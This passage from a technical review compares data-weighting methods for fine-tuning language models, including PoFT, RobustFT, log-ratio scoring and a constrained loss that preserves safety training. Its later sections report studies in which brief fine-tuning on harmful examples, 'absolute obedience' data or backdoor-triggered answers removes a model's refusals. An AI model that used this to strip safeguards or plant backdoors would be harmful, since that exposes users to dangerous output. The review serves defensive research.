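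*Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (Ai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to PoFT because it weights whole responses by comparing two models' likelihoods. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, writes solutions to a set of problems, then trains to match the next-token probabilities that a larger model, Qwen3-8B, gives along those solutions. The larger model gets some of the problems wrong when it tries them itself. To weight the small model's solutions to those problems, Ai and colleagues train a copy of the small model on only the other problems and measure how much this changes its likelihood for each solution. Solutions whose likelihood rises strongly and evenly get a weight of 0.35, and the others get 0.25 or 0.15.

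| Weight on problems the larger model failed | Average on three mathematics contests |
|---|---|
| Full | 55.0% |
| Zero | 55.5% |
| The same reduced weight for all | 56.4% |
| Weight based on likelihood | 57.1% |

Reducing the weight of the failures worked better than keeping them at full weight or discarding them, as advocates of soft filtering would predict. But two thirds of the improvement over full weight came from giving all the failures the same reduced weight, which requires no likelihoods. Comparing the two models added 0.7 points, and this gain is uncertain because the contests have only about 30 problems each.

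Other studies question whether solutions with wrong answers need filtering. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports almost the same score on the AIME 2025 contest after training on only correct solutions (32.3 per cent) as after training on a mixture of correct and incorrect ones (32.5 per cent). Correct solutions worked better for easy problems, and the mixture worked better for hard ones. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) used two language models to grade the steps in thousands of solutions with wrong answers and concluded that most were correct. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with correct ones left performance on general reasoning about the same.

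*Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written solutions with wrong answers were better training data than correct solutions written by people. The proposed reason is that the model-written text was closer to what the model being trained would produce. If so, a high likelihood can indicate that a demonstration is useful without indicating that it is correct. This would help explain how likelihood-based weights can improve a model even though they miss most factual errors. It would also make such improvements poor evidence that the weights detect noise.

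### Repairing the responses

Weighting and filtering both give up some of the data. RobustFT, the method of Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ROBUSTFT*, tries instead to replace wrong responses with better ones before ordinary SFT. It has four steps:

1. The model answers each prompt twice, once directly and once after several rounds of reasoning and self-criticism. If both answers agree with the response in the dataset, the example counts as clean.
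2. For every other prompt, the model writes a new answer with a few similar clean examples in front of it.
3. The model reviews this answer together with the earlier reasoned one and settles on a replacement response.
4. The method keeps the half of the repaired examples in which the model was most confident, judged by the average log-probability of the answer from step 2, and adds them to the clean ones.

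Luo and colleagues made 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the training data noisy in five datasets. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on four of them, where PubMedQA covers biomedical questions and DROP reading comprehension with numbers:

| Dataset | No fine-tuning | SFT at 30 / 50 / 70% noise | RobustFT at 30 / 50 / 70% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 59.5 / 47.5 / 37.3 | 68.2 / 68.0 / 67.6 |
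| ARC | 82.7 | 70.7 / 61.7 / 47.5 | 84.9 / 84.7 / 84.1 |
| PubMedQA | 72.0 | 66.4 / 36.7 / 32.8 | 75.8 / 75.6 / 75.0 |
| DROP | 87.2 | 85.3 / 78.6 / 66.4 | 90.3 / 88.5 / 87.9 |

With SFT, 30 per cent noise was enough to leave the model worse than before fine-tuning on all four datasets. Stronger models' scores dropped more. On MMLU with 30 per cent noise, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B stayed at its original score of about 55, while Gemma-2-9B fell from 70.3 to 63.6. At 70 per cent noise, all three models scored between 37 and 41.

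RobustFT scored above the original model throughout, and its scores hardly changed between 30 and 70 per cent noise. They were stable because the method accepts a response only if it agrees with the model's own answers, and the model writes all the replacements, so the original responses have little influence on what the model finally learns. However, a correct response that the model could not have produced will usually fail the check in step 1, and the method will then replace or drop it. PoFT has a milder form of this weakness, since it gives less weight to correct responses if the reference models assign them low likelihood.

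Luo and colleagues did not report SFT on clean data, so it is unclear how much of the damage their repairs undid. No one seems to have compared RobustFT with PoFT directly, but the two suit different data. All five of RobustFT's datasets have short answers, which are easy to check for agreement, whereas two good essays on the same subject may share hardly a sentence. PoFT can score an essay as easily as a multiple-choice answer, and it needs only one forward pass through each reference model, while RobustFT has to generate several new answers. For short factual answers, however, comparing the answers themselves can catch fluent errors that an average over tokens hides.

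## What makes a good reference model

PoFT's weights are useful only if an aligned model gives good responses a higher likelihood than bad ones. When both responses are plausible, the difference is barely detectable. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tested how often preference-tuned models gave a higher likelihood to the response that raters had preferred from a pair. On pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset, the preferred response had the higher length-normalised likelihood 54 per cent of the time for Zephyr-7B-DPO and Gemma-7B-IT, and 53 per cent for Tulu-2-DPO-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Without dividing by length, the figures were 40 to 42 per cent, probably because preferred responses are usually longer.

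More training of the same kind seems unlikely to help. Fine-tuning on only the preferred responses hardly changed the rankings, and DPO rarely corrected pairs that the model had ranked wrongly. On this evidence, likelihood is nearly useless for telling an excellent response from a mediocre one.

### What a high likelihood can reflect

A response may be likely under an aligned model because it is correct, has familiar content, follows the usual assistant style, or was in the model's training data. For each of these reasons, there is a case where likelihood is misleading. In the invented examples below, the target model scores every response at −1.0.

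| What raises the likelihood | Hard case | Reference score | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A fluent falsehood | −0.6 | 0.60 |
| Familiar content | A correct but unusual proof | −2.0 | 0.27 |
| Conventional style | A correct answer in curt, informal prose | −1.8 | 0.31 |
| Overlap with the reference model's training data | A poor response from that data | −0.5 | 0.62 |

The two bad responses get about twice the weight of the two good ones.

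*Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives an example of fluent but false output, in which a system should convey a sentence about the weather but produces "A dog is sleeping on the sofa". A language model that scores this sentence by itself can still assign it a high likelihood. A reference model in PoFT also conditions on the prompt, which should lower the likelihood of an irrelevant reply. A false answer that fits the prompt is harder to catch, such as "It is Sydney" in reply to a question about Australia's capital.

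A model can also give high likelihood to text that it cannot copy correctly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for Transformers with common ways of encoding a token's position, using the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If such a model can confidently copy one string at every length, then at large enough lengths there is another string that it copies wrongly, even though its average log-probability for the correct copy is almost as high as for the first string. For example, a model that confidently copies a long row of zeros may copy the same row ending in a 1 wrongly. It gives the final 1 a low probability, but one token among thousands hardly affects the average. In tests on a small Transformer and Gemma 3 4B, the two averages converged as the strings grew, with some irregularities for Gemma. The theorem concerns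 choosing between models, not weighting demonstrations, but it depends on averaging over tokens, which is also why one wrong step barely changes PoFT's weight.

Familiarity is a more mixed signal. PoFT suppresses an unusual proof much as it suppresses noise, but familiar data are often good training data. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) reports that SFT tended to help more when the dataset was already likely under the base model. The dataset's likelihood predicted the gains better than its similarity in topic to the benchmark did. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) applies this idea in GRAPE, which gathers several responses to each instruction and keeps those with the highest probability under the base model.

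In both cases the data are familiar to the model about to be trained. A reference model from another family measures how familiar the data are to itself, which may differ from how familiar they are to the model being trained. GRAPE also compares responses to the same instruction, so it does not penalise an instruction for being unusual. PoFT usually has one response per prompt, so an unusual but worthwhile problem can lower the reference score even if the response is the best available.

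Style has a strong effect on likelihood. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), Yuan, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers by people, then scored each response by its log-likelihood under the new model minus that under the original. In held-out pairs of a human answer and one from the original model, the human answer scored higher almost every time. The score poorly predicted which of two responses people preferred, and when the responses were of similar length, its agreement with their preferences fell to chance or reversed. Because the score is a difference between two models, the test doesn't isolate the aligned model's own likelihood. Still, it suggests that likelihoods contain far more information about whether a person or an assistant wrote a text than about how good it is. A curt but correct human answer may therefore get a low weight.

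A reference model that has already trained on the dataset it scores may distort the weights. Zephyr-7B-sft-full had trained on UltraChat200k before Fan and colleagues used it to score that dataset, but it was no worse a reference there than the other two models. PoFT scored 63.65 on the leaderboard with Zephyr alone, 63.59 with Yi-6B-Chat and 63.55 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This is weak evidence that overlap is harmless, because PoFT barely differs from SFT on UltraChat200k. Developers often can't check for overlap, since many aligned models come without a full account of their training data.

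Simpler measures may predict the value of a demonstration as well as a reference model does. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, sorted demonstrations by various measures, split them into low, middle and high groups of about equal token count, and fine-tuned on each group. The best predictor was response ratio, the share of an example that is the answer. It would be a low-compute baseline for any weight that requires a second model.

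### Whether the reference must be stronger

It seems natural to choose the most capable model available as the reference. Fan and colleagues' results give little support for this. They trained Mistral-7B with each reference model separately and with all three averaged:

| Reference | Its own leaderboard average | PoFT on UltraChat200k | PoFT on OpenHermes | PoFT on ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
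| None (SFT) | – | 63.34 | 61.94 | 63.66 |
| Zephyr-7B-sft-full | 58.17 | 63.65 | 64.18 | 64.07 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 60.30 | 63.59 | 62.95 | 64.13 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.16 | 63.55 | 64.29 | 64.07 |
| All three, averaged | – | 63.71 | 63.52 | 64.00 |

(The caption describes these as last-epoch results, but the SFT and three-model figures for UltraChat200k and ShareGPT match the averages over epochs in the main results.)

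A reference model doesn't have to outperform the model it helps to train, at least on this leaderboard. On OpenHermes, Zephyr is almost 4 points weaker than the SFT baseline, but using it as the reference still raised the score by 2.2 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is 10 points stronger than Zephyr but was only 0.1 points better as a reference. Yi is also stronger than Zephyr but was 1.2 points worse as a reference. On the other two datasets, the choice of reference made a difference of at most 0.1 points.

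One possible reason is that recognising a good response can be easier than producing one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They trained the small model Pythia-1B on pairs of valid and invalid Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Judged by how much training had changed its log-probabilities, the model picked the valid route in 99.3 per cent of unseen pairs, yet it could not generate a single valid route. This shows that likelihoods can help identify good responses even when the model cannot generate them. However, this model was trained on labelled pairs for exactly this task, while PoFT's reference models have had no such training on the defects in OpenHermes.

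Zephyr may also have an advantage because it descends from Mistral-7B, the target model in these runs. Irrelevant differences in difficulty between examples should cancel more fully when the two models are related. But they don't have to be related, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct did equally well and doesn't descend from Mistral-7B.

A less favourable explanation is that most of the gain comes from the weight shrinking, so any reasonable reference would work. The results on UltraChat200k and ShareGPT fit this explanation easily. Yi's lower score on OpenHermes suggests that the choice of reference does matter, but that score comes from a single run.

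DPO's reference model also seems to need little skill. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with seven reference models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They concluded that the choice made no significant difference, and that a reference model is best seen as a check on grammatical coherence. That is harmless in DPO because the preference pairs supply the information about quality, but PoFT gets that information only from the reference model, so a check on coherence alone would leave most bad demonstrations undetected.

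### Averaging several references

Fan and colleagues liken averaging the reference models' scores to majority voting, and argue that the average is more stable than a single model's score. They also tried taking the lowest or highest of the three reference scores for each demonstration. Suppose the reference models score a demonstration at −0.5, −0.6 and −3.0, and the target model scores it at −1.0. The demonstration's weight is 0.41 with the average, 0.12 with the minimum and 0.62 with the maximum. The minimum is low if any one model gives a low score, while the maximum is low only if all three do.

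| Rule | UltraChat200k | OpenHermes | ShareGPT | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 63.71 | 63.52 | 64.08 | 63.77 |
| Minimum | 63.61 | 64.13 | 64.05 | 63.93 |
| Maximum | 63.64 | 64.30 | 63.91 | 63.95 |

Fan and colleagues chose the average because it typically did best. It beat the next best rule on two datasets, but by only 0.07 and 0.03 points. On OpenHermes, where the differences are larger, it trailed the minimum by 0.61 and the maximum by 0.78. It also did worse there than Zephyr or Llama-3-8B-Instruct alone. The average did protect against choosing Yi, which had the lowest result of the three models, but picking one of the three at random would have given an expected score of 63.81, compared with 63.52 for the average.

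These results don't establish that the minimum or maximum is better either. The average always lies between the two, so if stricter or more lenient scoring helped, the average should come second. It came last on OpenHermes, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the rule.

Averaging works best when the models make different mistakes. If the errors of three equally accurate scorers have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is √((1 + 2ρ) / 3) times that of one scorer. This is 0.58 for independent errors but 0.93 for a correlation of 0.8. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) computed a value for partial responses from the raw scores behind each model's token probabilities, and found that different language models gave similar values. This measure differs from PoFT's likelihood score, and models can agree because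 they are right. But aligned models have learned from similar text, and three of them could easily favor the same assistant style.

Wu and Echarghaoui provide further evidence against combining references. They tested seven reference models, and on a dataset of safety preferences, ordinary DPO with any one of six of them beat every method that combined all seven. On UltraFeedback, only one combined method did better. Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that several references may pull the gradient in conflicting directions. In PoFT, the reference models affect only the size of a demonstration's gradient, so this conflict can't arise, and the results are only weak evidence against combining references there. Using a single reference is still more practical, because it requires a third as much scoring as using three, and Fan and colleagues' data show no clear loss from it.

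### Scoring the responses or rewriting them

A developer with access to an aligned model could also use it to generate a new response to every prompt, then train on those responses. Fan and colleagues did this with OpenHermes, generating responses with each of their reference models and training Mistral-7B on them with ordinary SFT.

| Model | SFT on its rewritten responses | PoFT with it as the only reference | Difference |
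|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 63.16 | 64.29 | 1.13 |
| Zephyr-7B-sft-full | 62.30 | 64.18 | 1.88 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 60.18 | 62.95 | 2.77 |

Fan and colleagues write that replacing the original responses with model-written ones degraded performance, sometimes to below the SFT baseline. Only training on Yi's responses scored below that baseline, which was 61.94. Training on responses from Llama-3 and Zephyr improved on it by 1.22 and 0.36 points. In this experiment, each model was more useful for weighting the original responses than for writing new ones.

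The difference makes sense for a weak model. When Yi writes the responses, its errors enter the training data and replace good answers as well as bad ones. If it only scores existing responses, a scoring error changes how strongly the target model learns from a response but leaves the text intact.

Stronger models don't reliably write better training responses either. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, had 20 models answer the same instructions and trained five small base models on the results. Gemma-2-9b-it was a better teacher than Gemma-2-27b-it for almost all of them, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was better than the 405B version. A base model with 4 billion parameters averaged 5.7 on two instruction-following benchmarks after training on GPT-4's responses, and 12.1 after training on those from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.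 Xu and colleagues suspect that the automatic judge penalised GPT-4's shorter answers, so length may explain part of this gap.

They explain the rest by compatibility between the writer and the model being trained. They measure a writer's usefulness by combining a reward model's rating of its responses with the responses' average loss under the base model, where a high loss counts against the writer. They therefore use likelihood to measure fit and a separate model to measure quality, whereas PoFT uses one number for both.

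Selecting the rewritten responses more carefully might narrow the gap with PoFT, but perhaps not by much. When Xu and colleagues sampled five responses per instruction and kept the one a reward model rated highest, the same base model scored 13.9, compared with 13.8 for a single random sample. Fan and colleagues' comparison also omits training on a teacher's full next-token distribution, which provides more information than a written response.

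### Subtracting the base model

One way to remove familiarity from the score is to measure how much alignment changed the likelihood of a response. The log-ratio score does this by comparing an aligned model with the pretrained model from which it came:

s(x, y) = (1/T) [ log p_aligned(y | x) − log p_base(y | x) ].

The log-ratio largely cancels differences in how predictable the text is. Its theoretical justification is the one behind DPO. After ideal preference training, the log-ratio of a whole response equals its reward, apart from a constant factor and a term that depends only on the prompt. Weighting a dataset means comparing demonstrations across prompts, where that term does not cancel, so a demonstration with a higher log-ratio need not have a higher reward.

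Here are the four hard cases again, with invented scores for the base model:

| Response | Aligned model | Base model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent falsehood | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Correct but unusual proof | −2.0 | −2.4 | 0.4 |
| Correct, curt and informal answer | −1.8 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Poor response from the aligned model's training data | −0.5 | −1.3 | 0.8 |

The unusual proof now scores above the falsehood. But alignment also changes a model's style and can leave traces of particular training examples, and subtracting the base model's score amplifies both effects. The poor response that was in the aligned model's training data therefore gets the highest score.

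This problem is clearest for a reference like Zephyr-7B-sft-full, which has had SFT but no preference training. Wang and colleagues show that SFT can also be derived as learning a log-ratio reward implicit in the demonstrations. A high log-ratio for Zephyr would therefore mainly mean that a response resembles UltraChat200k, its SFT dataset.

PoFT already makes a version of this correction when the target and reference models share a base. Writing r_base for the base model's likelihood score,

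r_ref − r_target = (r_ref − r_base) − (r_target − r_base).

Zephyr was fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, so with Mistral-7B as the target and Zephyr as the reference, τ compares how much each model's training has raised the likelihood of a response from the same starting point. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a different base, so when it is the reference, the weight also includes differences in pretraining. A developer could remove these differences by replacing r_ref with Llama's log-ratio and r_target with the target model's improvement since the start of fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues did not try this.

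Log-ratios also depend heavily on exact wording. Razin and colleagues trained four small models on pairs in which the chosen response agreed with a statement and the rejected one disagreed. They compared a reward model based on the log-ratio with one that scores the language model's internal representation of the text. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the second remained perfect, but the log-ratio was right only 2 per cent of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so learning to favour one wording had lowered the reward for others with the same meaning. They attribute this to the gradient, which raises the probability of the specific tokens in the chosen response and can lower that of plausible alternatives.

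In more realistic tests on chat data, log-ratios again did worse on paraphrased and translated responses, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The weakness therefore has more to do with wording than with topic. It could matter a lot for demonstrations, because two correct answers often share few words.

### Biases from pretraining

Alignment doesn't remove everything a model learned in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared models from the Llama and Gemma families on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama models gave relatively high probability to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma models gave relatively high probability to words about relationships, such as "love". This difference appeared in both the pretrained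 models and their instruction-tuned versions.

Christian and colleagues then computed log-ratios between the families. From Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among answers to that question and "Love" second lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes, and the gap generally grew with size. Preference training reduced such differences but didn't reliably remove them. When the researchers trained reward models from both families on the same preferences, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs. Two published reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000.

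These log-ratios compare Llama with Gemma. A log-ratio between an aligned model and its own base would cancel some of the bias the two share, so the finding is a greater concern for PoFT's plain likelihood than for that kind of log-ratio. It applies most directly to short answers to questions of value, where a single word can determine the weight. The effect should be negligible in a long explanation of a sorting algorithm.

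Raw log-ratios also exaggerate differences between tiny probabilities. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the other one in a million, their log-ratio is 6.9, although neither model is likely to write the token. Christian and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces it to almost nothing here. This suits their purpose of finding differences in what the models would write, but it is less suitable for weighting demonstrations, because it would also shrink the signal from a correct token to which both models give a low probability. Without this correction, however, one token like the one in the example moves the average log-ratio of a 20-token response by 0.35.

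### Coverage of how people write

Weighting can also change how well a model represents the range of answers people give. In September 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported that giving more weight to the human responses people prefer makes a model fit human writing less well. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit and StackExchange answers written and voted on by people. Within each question, they weighted every answer in proportion to exp(λs), where s is the answer's standardised preference score. Setting λ to 0 weights all answers equally, a positive λ favours popular answers, and a negative λ favours unpopular ones.

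In all four combinations of model and dataset, models trained with either λ = 1 or λ = −1 gave unseen human answers a lower likelihood than models trained with equal weights. Randomly shuffling the weights among the answers to each question also lowered this likelihood in all 40 runs, by at least as much as the unshuffled weights did. Unequal weights were therefore enough to cause the loss, regardless of which answers received more weight.

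For example, suppose people give two answers equally often, with preference scores of 1 and −1. At λ = 1, the training target gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly this target fits people's actual answers, is 0.43. Reversing the weights gives the same divergence, and only equal weights reduce it to zero.

The argument also applies to PoFT when a dataset contains several answers to the same prompt, because PoFT's weights are unequal too. The loss should usually be smaller. In the simplified version of PoFT without length normalisation, a reference model that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would move the target model to 0.70 and 0.30, a divergence of 0.08. Dividing by length weakens the effect further for long answers. If the reference model's probabilities matched the human probabilities, PoFT would reproduce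 the human distribution exactly, whereas Yuan and colleagues' fixed weights distort it whenever people prefer some answers to others.

The proof doesn't apply directly to most instruction datasets, because they have only one response per prompt, but the weights can still favour some kinds of writer over others. An aligned model's likelihood is probably lowest for informal or idiosyncratic answers, so PoFT would tend to reduce the influence of such answers throughout a dataset, while random weights would not. No one seems to have measured this. One could test it by training one model with PoFT and another with SFT on a human-written dataset such as Dolly, then comparing the likelihoods they assign to held-out human answers.

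Whether the loss matters depends on the model's purpose. A coding assistant has little need to match the range of writing found on Reddit. Yuan and colleagues also point out that closer imitation of people makes impersonation and manipulation easier. But if researchers will use the model to simulate survey respondents, a reference model trained as an assistant would be a poor choice, and weighting human answers equally would probably be safer.

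## Using the model's own aligned starting point as the reference

Developers often fine-tune a model that is already aligned, and they can use its starting checkpoint as the reference. The two models share a tokenizer, so a method can compare them token by token. They are identical at the start, so comparing them then gives no information about a demonstration's quality. As training proceeds, the comparison measures how far the target model has moved from its starting point. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, use this to preserve a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, when someone later fine-tunes it on other data.

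### Why the first few tokens matter

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. They tested models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6 per cent of the instructions. When the researchers started each of its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent.

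Fine-tuning can quickly undo such shallow training. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and its harmful-response rate rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent in six gradient steps. The gradients were largest on the first few tokens, where a compliant answer differs most from the refusal the model would have given.

Harmless data can have a similar but milder effect. Aligned models often open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas examples in many task datasets start with the answer. This mismatch also produces large gradients on the opening tokens, and Qi and colleagues suggest that these gradients incidentally disrupt the model's refusals. After ten steps on Samsum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, the harmful-response rate was already 22.1 per cent.

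*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a formula that helps explain why the opening of a response matters. To a first approximation, changing the next-token probabilities after a particular opening affects a model's overall alignment in proportion to how often the model writes that opening. If an aligned model starts a compliant response to a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts, what it has learned to write next affects only 0.1 per cent of its responses. Once fine-tuning makes the compliant opening common, what follows it affects many of them.

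### The constrained loss

Let pₜ be the target model's probability for the demonstrated token at position t, given everything before it, and let aₜ be the aligned starting model's probability for the same token. The constrained fine-tuning objective is

L = −Σ (2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log [pₜ / aₜ] ),

summed over the tokens of the response. The constant βₜ sets the strength of the constraint at each position. Differentiating gives the ordinary cross-entropy gradient for each token, multiplied by

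wₜ = 2σ( βₜ (log aₜ − log pₜ) ) = 2 / (1 + (pₜ / aₜ)^βₜ).

Before the first update, pₜ equals aₜ, so every weight is exactly 1, whatever the value of βₜ. The factor 2/βₜ in the loss ensures this. A weight falls below 1 when the target model gives the token a higher probability than the starting model did, and rises above 1, up to a maximum of 2, when it gives the token a lower one.

| Target probability ÷ starting probability | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 2 |
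|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

Suppose the aligned model gives a compliant opening token a probability of 0.001, and training pushes that probability towards 0.5. If unweighted SFT raised the log-probability at a steady rate, the same rise with the weight applied would take about 1.2 times as long with β = 0.1, 4 times as long with β = 0.5 and 10,000 times as long with β = 2. Like PoFT's weight, this weight never reaches zero, but with β = 2 it gets so close that the difference hardly matters in practice.

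The two extremes of β follow from writing one term of the loss as (2/β) log(1 + exp(βΔ)), with Δ = log a − log p. When β is very small, this is approximately

(2/β) log 2 + log a − log p.

Only −log p depends on the target model, so the objective reduces to ordinary cross-entropy. When β is very large, the term approaches 2 · max(Δ, 0), which is zero when the target model's probability is at least as high as the starting model's. The two probabilities are equal when training begins, so the model has nothing left to learn in this limit.

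Qi and colleagues prove that this limiting loss is zero only if the target model's probabilities match the aligned model's exactly. The proof assumes that any token might follow any context in the data. In a real dataset, most contexts occur once, with a single next token. The limiting loss then requires only that this token's probability does not fall, and does not directly restrict how the remaining probability is divided among other tokens.

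### How it differs from PoFT

The constrained loss is exactly twice the PoFT loss when the response is one token long, β = 1, and there is a single reference model, but the methods differ in almost every other way.

| | PoFT | Constrained objective |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One weight for the whole response | A separate weight for each token |
| Strength setting | None | β, which can vary with position |
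| Reference | One or more separate aligned models | The target model's own starting checkpoint |
| Weight at the start | Between 0 and 1, depending on the scores | 1 for every token |
| Aim | Less influence for poor demonstrations | Safety training that survives later fine-tuning |

The constrained objective treats harmful and harmless demonstrations alike at first, and later reduces the weight of any token whose probability has risen a lot. It therefore limits how much the model learns of both useful and harmful new behaviour, and the developer has to use β to choose where that limit is worthwhile.

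Qi and colleagues also derive their loss from reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the aligned model. Their derivation uses the Bradley-Terry model and assumes that the demonstrated token is preferable to what the aligned model would have written. This is false for the harmful data that the method is meant to protect against. It is therefore safer to judge the loss by its gradient than by the preference used to derive it, as with PoFT's premise that the target model should score higher than the aligned model on every demonstration.

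### Results on Llama-2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. They tested three kinds of harmful training data: harmful requests with compliant answers, examples that teach the model to see itself as absolutely obedient, and a backdoor, where the answers are harmful only if the prompt contains a trigger phrase. They also used three harmless datasets. SQL Create Context, one of these, asks for database queries. The figures are harmful-response rates on HEx-PHI in per cent, averaged over three runs:

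| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat: before / SFT / constrained | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT: before / SFT / constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.5 / 88.9 / 4.6 | 1.8 / 81.6 / 1.9 |
| Absolute obedience | 0 / 79.5 / 8.1 | 0 / 83.6 / 9.1 |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 1.7 / 90.9 / 10.9 | 1.8 / 82.3 / 1.9 |
| Samsum | 1.5 / 23.4 / 3.2 | 1.8 / 2.0 / 2.4 |
| SQL Create Context | 1.5 / 15.4 / 3.2 | 1.8 / 2.8 / 2.4 |
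| GSM8K | 1.5 / 3.3 / 2.0 | 1.8 / 2.9 / 1.7 |

The reduction is large for both models on harmful data. Gemma's rate stayed below 3 per cent with plain SFT on harmless data, so only Llama-2's rate could fall by much there.

The constraint reduced Llama-2's performance most in mathematics. After training on GSM8K, the model solved 37.4 per cent of the test problems with the constraint and 41.7 per cent with SFT. The drops on the other two tasks were smaller. On Samsum, which measures overlap with a reference summary, it scored 50.1 with the constraint and 51.7 with SFT. Gemma's GSM8K score did not fall, at 63.6 per cent with the constraint and 63.3 per cent with SFT.

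Varying β shows that it matters where in the response β is large. With β = 0.1 at every token, 86.2 per cent of Llama-2's responses were harmful after training on the harmful examples, hardly better than with SFT. With β = 2 at every token, only 0.5 per cent were harmful, but training on GSM8K reduced accuracy from 25.5 per cent to 2.1 per cent. A strong constraint on every token therefore did not simply preserve the starting model. This may be partly because the loss leaves the probabilities of tokens outside the demonstration free to change.

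### How much of the effect is warm-up

The comparison above has a serious confound. The constrained runs began with ten steps of warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually to its full value, and the standard SFT runs did not. Qi and colleagues added the warm-up because every weight starts at 1, so the first updates are those of ordinary SFT and could damage the refusals before the constraint takes hold. They report the missing combinations for Llama-2 in an appendix:

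| | SFT | SFT with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate, harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Harmful rate, absolute obedience | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Harmful rate, Samsum | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Harmful rate, SQL Create Context | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Accuracy after training on GSM8K | 41.7 | 41.6 | 37.2 | 37.4 |

On Samsum, warm-up alone produced nearly all of the improvement, and the constraint alone produced almost none. Qi and colleagues conclude that the safety gain comes mostly from the constrained objective. That is right for the harmful examples, where warm-up alone did nothing, but wrong for Samsum. A developer who trusts the data could probably get most of the protection from a ten-step warm-up and avoid losing four points of accuracy on GSM8K. Against harmful data, the constraint is necessary and works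 best with warm-up.

### Later tests

Later experiments found the same pattern on Llama-2. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the model on the same kind of harmful examples. With the constrained objective, the harmful-response rate was 25.2 per cent without warm-up and 6.1 per cent with it. They write that warm-up weakens the defences, which contradicts these figures, and they left it out of most of their experiments. Many of their comparisons therefore understate how well the constraint can work. On Samsum, the constrained objective without warm-up had a rate of 20.0 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for SFT.

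*LookAhead Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found almost no safety benefit from the constraint on harmless data. After training on Samsum, Llama-2 responded safely to 69.7 per cent of harmful instructions with the constraint and 69.1 per cent without it. After training on GSM8K, accuracy was 35.6 per cent with the constraint and 42.9 per cent without it, a larger drop than Qi and colleagues reported.

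The paper's own method changes the data without changing the loss. One version adds a notice to each prompt that the answer begins with "Let's solve this problem.", and starts the demonstrated answer with those words. The opening tokens become easy to predict, so they produce little gradient. This version raised the safe rate after fine-tuning on Samsum to 96.7 per cent, with a GSM8K accuracy of 40.8 per cent.

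On newer models the results vary widely. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, trained four models on 4,500 task examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. They measured task accuracy and the share of harmful responses on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests:

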